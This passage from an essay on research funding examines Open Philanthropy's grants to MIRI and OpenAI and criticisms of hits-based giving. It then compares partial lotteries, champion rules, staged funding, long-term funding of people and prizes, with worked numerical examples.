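Judging the grant only by its main goal would miss its contribution to protein design, but someone who read only the current account might think that Open Philanthropy had mainly been betting on AI. Other evidence from the time supports a more favorable view of its foresight. The Science Philanthropy Alliance noted that about $5.6 million of the grant would pay for basic protein research, including machine learning methods for Rosetta. In Haydon's *Open Philanthropy Project awards $11.3M to UW’s Institute for Protein Design*, Chris Somerville, who helped investigate the grant, said that it would produce widely useful techniques whether or not it led to a vaccine, so he had identified the general way the grant might be useful. Nobody knows how much of Baker's later success depended on the grant, since he was already a leader in his field.

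### The grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Outsiders can also use reasons recorded at the time to assess a decision before its outcome is known. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published a detailed explanation of a $500,000 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical and computer science research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, which was highly theoretical and did not fit an established academic field.

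MIRI chose five papers and results for review. Four technical advisors, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written papers. One Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, although one paper impressed its outside reviewer and another got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

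The advisors also generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safer. But they disagreed about how useful the work could be. Paul Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic, which could have come from deeper understanding or from greater sympathy with MIRI's approach.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a bad review was about as likely whether the work was good or poor, so it was almost no evidence of quality. But then neither MIRI nor a group whose work really was poor could persuade a funder through an ordinary review. Open Philanthropy went ahead with the review because it saw no compelling alternative, and it treated its conclusions as uncertain.

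Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but still gave MIRI $500,000. It thought its assessment could be wrong, and that MIRI would bring more people and more varied ideas into a neglected field. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work explaining why it is hard to give AI systems the right goals, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would signal its attitude. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date, to study the questions in its research plans. People who read only the announcement would not have learned that the funder had strong reservations about that research.

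In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. One major reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, and Open Philanthropy had previously found no one of similar standing who was as enthusiastic. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the field. However, it remained skeptical of the research's value overall because of its advisors' opinions.

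In 2016, Open Philanthropy had said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, so the renewal was no surprise. But it had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, when it would probably require a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from a newer research program, or some other new benefit. The three-year grant committed money beyond that date. The new review made a stronger case for the quality of one result, but the advisors had also doubted whether the research was relevant.

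How much weight the review deserved depends partly on how many similar researchers Open Philanthropy had consulted, because the most favorable of several opinions tends to be too favorable. Open Philanthropy now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Such a chance is a reason to give some money, but without a rough probability and value, it could justify almost any amount. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.65 million more over two years, and its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little.

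The published reasons make this criticism possible, but they are not a complete record of the decision. The people who investigated the grant did not write the 2016 explanation, and MIRI's staff reviewed it before publication. Requiring written reasons can also affect which grants staff recommend. Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, warns that staff who have to convince less informed decision-makers may recommend grants that are easy to justify instead of the ones they think are best.

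### Objections to hits-based giving

Critics can reasonably ask what would count against a hits-based funder, since it can call each failure an expected cost and each success a vindication. In 2016, Karnofsky said he expected outsiders to often see Open Philanthropy as overconfident and poorly informed, because good unusual bets look that way, though he accepted that they might sometimes be right. If good bets do look that way, an outsider's bad impression is weak evidence against the funder.

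But the approach is testable if a funder says in advance what counts as a hit and how many it expects. If a funder is right to expect hits from 10 percent of its grants, the chance of 44 failures in a row is less than 1 percent. A funder that hasn't defined a hit in advance can avoid reporting such a run by counting some other benefit as a hit. That may be justified, as with the protein design grant, so an independent evaluator should make the judgment.

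Hoffman (2017) argues in *Effective altruism is self-recommending* that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell were asking for more and more trust without showing results. GiveWell measured its own impact by the attention it received and the money it had directed to charities. It once estimated that VillageReach, which helped with immunization in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt its original conclusion, but still counted the money sent to VillageReach as part of its impact. Hoffman compares this to a child covering her own behavior chart with stickers.

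Open Philanthropy has since published its study of staff forecasts and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, a list of disappointments. These address part of Hoffman's criticism, but the funder's own staff scored the forecasts and wrote the list. Hoffman wants donors to wait for audited results before giving more, though he admits this would slow down good programs. For hits-based grants, waiting for enough hits could take decades. Outside auditors could check much sooner whether completed projects did what the funder had predicted.

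Hoffman also criticizes a $30 million grant to the AI company OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, and a leading researcher there was Karnofsky's housemate and future brother-in-law. Hoffman says this would not matter if the case for the grant were clearly good, but he thought the case was weak and so found it worrying. Karnofsky accepts that relying on trusted people can lead to choices based on relationships instead of merit. But in 2016 he argued that people who understand a neglected idea often know each other, so a funder that excluded friends could miss some of its best grants.

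As a partial safeguard, he proposed that decision-makers understand and feel excited about at least half of what a staff member funds, see how another 40 percent might be exciting, and defer completely on no more than 10 percent. This limits blind trust in any one staff member, but it does not help if the decision-makers share that person's mistakes. Outside reviewers can provide a better check, as they did for MIRI, if the funder doesn't choose them for their sympathy with the project.

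Venture capital is also a poor comparison when failures do harm, because an investor can lose only the stake, while a failed charitable project can leave other people worse off. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a badly run campaign might set back its own cause. In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's way of communicating had made AI researchers more dismissive of safety concerns. Hoffman feared that the OpenAI grant would make the company seem more trustworthy on safety than it was.

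Even a modest chance of harm can greatly reduce a risky grant's value. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, a 10 percent chance of causing 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 200 deaths prevented, compared with 500 if it carried no risk of harm. Coefficient Giving's examples of disappointing grants all concern projects that achieved too little, so they do not help in estimating how often its grants do harm.

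## Lotteries, single champions, staged grants and prizes

Funders who accept that most of their projects will fail still have to choose among proposals, and their reviewers usually can't rank the good ones reliably. Some funders have therefore tried methods that depend less on ranking.

### Partial lotteries

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers screen the proposals and the funder draws winners at random from those that pass. This assumes that reviewers can recognize bad proposals but can't tell which of the good ones will do best. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, urged the NIH to adopt a version of this system.

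1. Reviewers decide which proposals deserve funding. If the NIH can pay for 10 percent of them, about 20 to 30 percent should pass.
2. A computer draws proposals from this group until the money runs out.
3. Proposals that passed but lost go into the next draw, four months later. Each researcher can have only one proposal in a draw.

One argument for awarding grants by lottery is that the existing system is "already in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". A real lottery ignores an applicant's fame, sex and race. It also spares reviewers from arguing over small differences between good proposals.

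Fang and Casadevall answer the objection that a lottery replaces merit with chance by noting that reviewers still judge merit at the first stage, and that the evidence does not show they can do more. How much a lottery loses depends on how well scores predict results among the stronger proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10 percent of proposals average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 30 percent average 1.16. Drawing from the top 30 percent therefore keeps about two thirds of the benefit of funding the top 10 percent, provided scores predict results equally well at every level. There is no loss if scores don't predict results among the proposals that remain after the weak ones are removed.

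The loss from a lottery could be larger when a few projects produce most of the value, since Li and Agha found that NIH scores were most informative at the very top. A funder can reduce this risk by first funding the few proposals that all reviewers consider outstanding, then choosing among the other good ones by lottery. Gigerenzer and colleagues think this version may be better. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, has piloted it.

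The Swiss National Science Foundation uses reviewers' scores to decide how large the lottery should be. A statistical model estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, as Heyard, Pina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking*. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and puts those whose range crosses it into the lottery.

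The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to use a partial lottery. Since 2013 it has used one for its Explorer Grants, which support early research that could transform a field. Panel members read short anonymous applications and decide whether each idea is viable and potentially transformative. Every application that meets both conditions enters the draw. In a survey of 126 applicants, 63 percent found the lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40 percent favored one for other grants.

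A lottery cannot fund an idea that reviewers have screened out. The NIH's reviewers would probably have screened out Mario Capecchi's gene project in 1980, for example. A very unusual proposal with a 20 percent chance of passing the screen and a 30 percent chance in the draw has a 6 percent chance of being funded. A funder can help such proposals by loosening the screen, but this also lets in more bad ones.

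Lotteries may do more for proposals that divide reviewers. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) argue in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* that a panel seeking consensus tends to drop these proposals, while a lottery gives them the same chance as proposals that everyone finds fairly good. They also note that almost nobody has tested whether partial lotteries lead to riskier research.

A random draw also lets a funder measure what its money achieved, because proposals that passed the screen but lost the draw are a fair comparison group for those that won. The organizers of the Nigerian business plan competition used this comparison to show that their grants helped businesses survive.

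### Drawing lots before the review

Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education holds its lottery before reviewers see any applications. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) examines the foundation's Freiraum program, which funds new approaches to university teaching. The 2024 round went as follows.

1. Applicants sent in 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters, and 5,792 were eligible.
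2. The foundation drew 500 of these at random and invited full proposals.
3. It received 461 proposals. Two peers and a student reviewed each one.
4. A committee chose 152 projects.

The main benefit was less wasted work. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on an outline and 72 hours on a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in working time, and that an ordinary competition would have cost €13.1 million, more than a quarter of the €50 million in grants. The second figure depends on how many applicants would have written a full proposal without the lottery, which they estimated from a survey that about 16 percent of applicants answered. Grants for teaching are also rare in Germany, so an ordinary competition might have attracted unusually many proposals.

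Women made up 41 percent of applicants and 38 percent of winners in 2022, before the lottery. In 2024 they made up 45 percent of applicants and 47 percent of winners. But in 2022 the foundation accepted proposals in order of arrival until it had about 600, which may have favored people with time to write quickly. The increase therefore doesn't show that a lottery attracts more women than ordinary peer review does.

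Among applicants, 49.6 percent preferred the lottery and 47.8 percent preferred an ordinary competition. Most liked the lottery's smaller workload but expected an ordinary competition to fund better projects. Luebber and colleagues could not test that expectation because they were not allowed to read the proposals. Reviewers said the quality was about what they had expected.

An eligible outline had less than a 9 percent chance of reaching a reviewer. If one idea had been worth more than all the others combined, the foundation would probably never have read a full proposal for it. Missing the best idea matters less for teaching projects, whose benefits may be fairly similar, than in a field where a few projects are enormously important and experts can sometimes recognize them.

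Denmark's Villum Foundation now uses a very similar method. But Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the US National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and the main British, French and German funders had explored partial lotteries without adopting them.

### One enthusiastic evaluator

Under a *champion rule*, a project gets money if a single evaluator strongly supports it. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture capital firms, and 35 replied. For the youngest startups, 60 percent of the firms let one partner make an investment whatever the others thought. Another 30 percent allowed this unless a colleague vetoed the investment. For somewhat older startups, only 20 percent used a champion rule, and most firms required a majority or a consensus.

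The firms say they use the rule to "catch outliers", according to *Catching outliers*, the later version of the study by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues. The researchers built a model to show why this could work. In it, a startup's value is the sum of its features, such as its technology and its market, and each partner can judge a different feature. If a feature can occasionally be extraordinary, a huge success will usually have one extraordinary feature and many ordinary ones, so most partners will see something ordinary and vote no. If features instead follow a bell curve, the best startups tend to be good in many ways, and a majority vote works better.

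In a numerical example, five partners make 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times the money is 56 percent under a champion rule, 20 percent under majority voting and 15 percent if all partners must agree. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that the example exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that what one partner sees is unrelated to what the others see. The survey shows that firms use the champion rule, but not that it improves their returns.

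Returns fit the idea that the rule suits young companies best. Among first investments in startups, even the 75th percentile returned nothing, but the 99th percentile returned 125 times the money invested. Among investments in the third funding round or later, the 99th percentile returned only 20 times.

### When a divided vote is only noise

Suppose three reviewers score one proposal 4, 4 and 4 and another 7, 4 and 1. Both average 4, so a funder that ranks by averages treats them as equal. A funder that lets a single champion decide picks the second. Gius found that disagreement predicts success mainly for distinctive startups, which suggests that the 7 can be informative, but whether it is depends on why the reviewers disagree.

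If the reviewers assessed different features, the 7 may come from the only one able to see what is exceptional about the project. If they all assessed the same thing and made random errors of similar size, the average captures all the information about merit in the scores, and the two proposals are equally promising.

A champion rule can fund many weaker proposals when reviewers' disagreement is random. For example, a funder might receive 100 proposals, of which one deserves a 6 and the rest deserve a 4. Three reviewers score each proposal, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the funder supports every proposal with at least one score of 6.5 or more, it has a 75 percent chance of funding the best one but also funds about 14 others. If it instead requires an average score of at least 5.4, it has about the same chance of funding the best proposal but funds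 only about five others.

A proposal may also score highly only because its reviewer is generous. In a 2024 trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues reported in *Applicants as reviewers* (2026) that differences between reviewers explained 20 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals only 9 percent. A regular panel judged the same 140 proposals and chose eleven. The applicants chose ten, and only three proposals were on both lists.

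A funder should therefore check how often the enthusiast gives a 7 and ask what they noticed that the others missed. If they name a specific fact about the project, the other reviewers can say whether they knew it. These questions work best before the reviewers learn each other's scores. Stephan and Franzoni cite an experiment in which panel members lowered their scores after learning that a colleague had given a lower one, but did not raise them after seeing a higher one.

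### How champion rules fail

Champions may support a project because they like the people involved or would benefit personally. In Malenko and colleagues' model, the advantage of a champion rule disappears if partners care too much about their own favorites. They suggest this may be why large companies seldom seem to use the rule for their own research projects.

*Discussion of “Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty”* (Hacamo, 2025) summarizes evidence of such favoritism at a startup accelerator, a program that backs and advises young companies. Judges gave higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or school. This bias largely disappeared when judges worked as a group. Consensus rules were also better on average at detecting good startups, though a rule can improve the average choice and still miss the rare startup that becomes extremely valuable.

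Some research funders have limited the risk by giving each panel member a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal regardless of the other votes. The Villum Foundation has allocated 15 percent of one program's budget this way. Stephan and Franzoni report that about half of Villum's golden-ticket projects, and all of the Volkswagen Foundation's, would not have been funded on their scores. Golden tickets therefore change which projects get money, but nobody has run a randomized trial to test whether the choices are better. Villum also hid applicants' names from reviewers, which makes the effect of the tickets harder to isolate.

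Funders can also use disagreement among reviewers without letting one person decide. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists typically prefer to fund projects that divide reviewers more, especially if the scientists know the subject well. The paper estimates that following these preferences would change 10 percent of the NIH's marginal funding decisions. It doesn't show whether the projects scientists prefer would be more likely to succeed.

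### Asking for probability and value separately

Two reviewers can give different scores even if they agree about a proposal's prospects. Both may think it has a 5 percent chance of curing a disease, but one gives it a 7 because a cure would be so valuable and the other gives it a 1 because it will probably fail. Stephan and Franzoni propose asking reviewers for the probability and the value separately. The funder can then multiply the two.

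A project with a 60 percent chance of a result worth 3 and a project with a 20 percent chance of a result worth 9 are both worth 1.8 on average. *Funding risky research* (Franzoni, 2023) uses a similar comparison and suggests that reviewers who give only one overall score would probably underrate the riskier project. In 2,105 reviews from a Swedish research foundation, the score for technical quality had more than twice as much influence on the overall score as the score for relevance to society.

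The proposal also asks about useful secondary results, because a project can miss its main goal and still discover something. With values *u*₁ and *u*₂ and probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂, Stephan and Franzoni calculate the score as

*u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂ + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)*P*₁*P*₂.

The last term seems to be a mistake. If the total value is just the values of the two results added together, the first two terms already include the cases in which both occur, so the formula counts those cases twice. A funder should include the last term only if the two results are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

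Separate scores also give the funder a probability it can later check. But no one had used the method to award grants when Stephan and Franzoni wrote. Reviewers may also be bad at estimating small probabilities, and raising an estimate from 1 percent to 5 percent makes a project look five times as valuable. The optimizer's curse still applies, so the highest calculated score will usually be too high.

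Sometimes reviewers have no good basis for estimating a probability. In *Uncertainty and risk-taking in science*, Franzoni (2022) distinguishes this radical uncertainty from high risk. Drawing from an urn of half red and half yellow marbles is risky, but we know the odds. If nobody knows the mix, drawing a few marbles would help much more than asking for a more careful estimate.

### Paying for the cheapest informative test first

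In *staged funding*, a funder pays for a small test and continues only if the result is good enough. This assumes that the early result helps predict the final one. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion and a 99 percent chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $10 million, so an investor who pays for everything at once loses $1 million on average.

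Now suppose a test can sort such startups into two groups. The one in ten that pass each have a 10 percent chance of success, and the rest have none.

1. The investor pays for the test.
2. If the startup fails, the investor stops and saves the $11 million.
3. If it passes, its expected value is $100 million. After the $11 million investment, the expected gain is $89 million.
4. Since one startup in ten passes, the test is worth 0.1 × $89 million, or $8.9 million.

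Any test that costs less than $8.9 million makes the startup worth backing. If the test costs $1 million, an investor can test 100 startups for $100 million and fully fund the ten that pass for $110 million. On average, this produces one $1 billion company for $210 million. Funding all 100 without testing would also produce one on average, but would cost $1.1 billion.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose this one wrongly rejects 30 percent of the startups that have a chance and wrongly passes 20 percent of the hopeless ones. Then 25 percent of all startups pass, and those that pass have a 2.8 percent chance of success. The value of the test falls to $4.25 million. The test can still be a good investment, but it rejects three out of ten future giants, and the investor will never know which ones they were.

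The order of tests also matters, and the most informative test may not be the best one to start with. Suppose a project has to pass both a $100,000 customer survey and a $1 million engineering test, and has an even chance of passing each. Starting with the survey costs $600,000 on average, because half the projects never reach the engineering test. Starting with the engineering test costs $1.05 million on average.

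A startup funded in stages may pass its test and then find that investors have run out of money or lost interest in its industry. An investor can prevent this by investing more at the start, but then saves less by stopping if the startup fails its test. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this problem is worst for the most novel startups, which also benefit most from staging.

Staging also draws money toward ideas that are cheap to test, even if others matter more. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report industry estimates that an early test of an internet business once cost $5 million but could cost less than $50,000 by 2015, partly because of rented computing. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that the share of innovation in complex technologies fell as investors adapted to cheaper tests. An early test of a new clean energy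 source may cost far more and reveal less.

Staged funding works only if the funder is willing to stop. Investors may keep funding a project because they are attached to it or want a reputation for standing by founders. Although tolerating failure can make founders bolder, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who promise to do so will avoid the most experimental startups, because they can't cut their losses.

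### Long-term funding of people

Early tests can mislead when good research takes years to show any result. A scientist who has to report progress after 18 months will probably choose a project that produces some by then. A funder can instead choose a researcher, fund them for many years and let them change direction. This assumes that the funder is better at recognizing good researchers than good projects, and that early results would be of little use.

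The best-known evidence is a 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, which Stephan and Franzoni summarize. It compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists funded by the NIH. HHMI, an American foundation, gives longer grants and does not demand early results. Its scientists used more novel keywords in their papers and produced both more hits and more flops.

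HHMI's scientists had more hits and more flops, which suggests that they took greater risks. If HHMI had simply chosen better scientists who worked in the same way, we would expect more hits and fewer flops. But HHMI may have chosen people who were already inclined to take risks. Matching scientists with similar records makes the comparison fairer, but it can't remove differences that the records don't show. Stephan and Franzoni therefore say it isn't clear whether the results come from how HHMI chooses people or from how it treats them afterward. Assigning long and short grants at random among equally qualified scientists would separate the two.

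Germany's Max Planck Society goes further by building research around leading scientists and giving its directors money every year without requiring proposals. Gigerenzer and colleagues credit this model with more than a century of success, but note that it can support only a few people and that 82 percent of the directors in 2021 were men. A funder that chooses people by their past successes also has to separate skill from luck, and a long commitment makes its mistakes more expensive.

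### Prizes and payment after results

A funder can avoid predicting which attempts will succeed by paying only for those that do. In a prize competition, the funder announces a goal and a reward, competitors finance their own attempts, and judges check who has met the goal. The funder must be able to describe success in advance and recognize it afterward.

The US defense research agency DARPA used prizes to encourage the development of self-driving vehicles, so it did not have to judge beforehand which team had the best design. In 2004, it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross a desert course fastest within a time limit, but none finished. It raised the prize to $2 million in 2005, and five vehicles completed that year's course.

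With a prize, someone still has to judge an idea's chances before the outcome is known. If entering costs a team $500,000, a $2 million prize is worth pursuing for the money only if the team thinks its chance of winning is above 25 percent. The team must also be able to afford to lose. The prize therefore moves the financial risk from the funder to the competitors and whoever finances them. Gigerenzer and colleagues warn that this favors laboratories that already have money. An investor could pay a poor team's costs in return for a share of the prize, but would then have the same difficulty judging novel ideas as any other funder.

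Prizes also reward luck. Stanford's car won in 2005 after overtaking a Carnegie Mellon vehicle that had engine trouble. Both vehicles crossed the desert without a driver, but only Stanford received the $2 million. A funder can reduce the effect of luck by rewarding everyone who reaches the goal, or by dividing the money according to performance.

When nobody can describe the goal in advance, a funder can reward valuable work after the fact. The NIH does something similar for scientists in its own laboratories. Fang and Casadevall explain that reviewers usually base these scientists' future funding on their recent accomplishments, while outside applicants have to propose future work. The in-house program receives about a tenth as much money as the outside grants. Newcomers have few accomplishments to judge, so they need someone else to pay for their first results.

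*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that reviewing work after it is finished can encourage scientists to take risks. Reviewers of a proposal have to account for how unlikely a surprising result is, while reviewers of finished work already have the result. Most scientists face both kinds of review, since they need a grant before they start and a journal to accept the paper afterward. Paying for results won't help scientists much if they can't get the first grant.

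Payment after results can also encourage harmful gambles. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 30 percent chance of causing 3,000. On average, it causes 400 more deaths than it prevents, but it may still be profitable if a funder rewards successes and nobody pays for the harm. Paying for results can create the wrong incentive even when projects are harmless, because a careful experiment that rules out a promising idea may earn nothing. A funder that wants such experiments has to reward informative failures too, and assess the risks people took as well as the results.

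### Matching the method to the problem

A funder can combine these methods, for example by using a lottery to choose which proposals get a small first grant, then continuing only those with good early results. Franzoni suggests staged funding when a project could clearly be valuable but nobody knows how likely it is to succeed, and a small seed grant when the work is likely to succeed but its value is unclear. When both the value and the chance of success are unclear, she suggests *block funding*, which gives researchers money without tying it to a particular project.

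| Method | Conditions that suit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery after review | Reviewers can reject bad proposals but can't rank good ones | Can't help ideas that reviewers screen out |
| Lottery before review | Very many applicants, costly proposals and projects of fairly similar value | May discard an exceptional idea unread |
| Champion rule | Skewed returns, and evaluators who know different things | Favoritism and random high scores |
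| Separate probability and value | Reviewers can make rough estimates of both | Small probabilities are hard to estimate |
| Staged grants | A cheap early test says a lot about the final result | Neglects ideas that are slow or expensive to test |
| Long-term funding of people | Early results say little, but researchers' ability is visible | Mistakes last for years |
| Prizes | The funder can define success, and competitors can afford to lose | Excludes people without money |
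| Payment for past work | Value is easier to recognize afterward than to define in advance | Rewards luck and can encourage harmful gambles |
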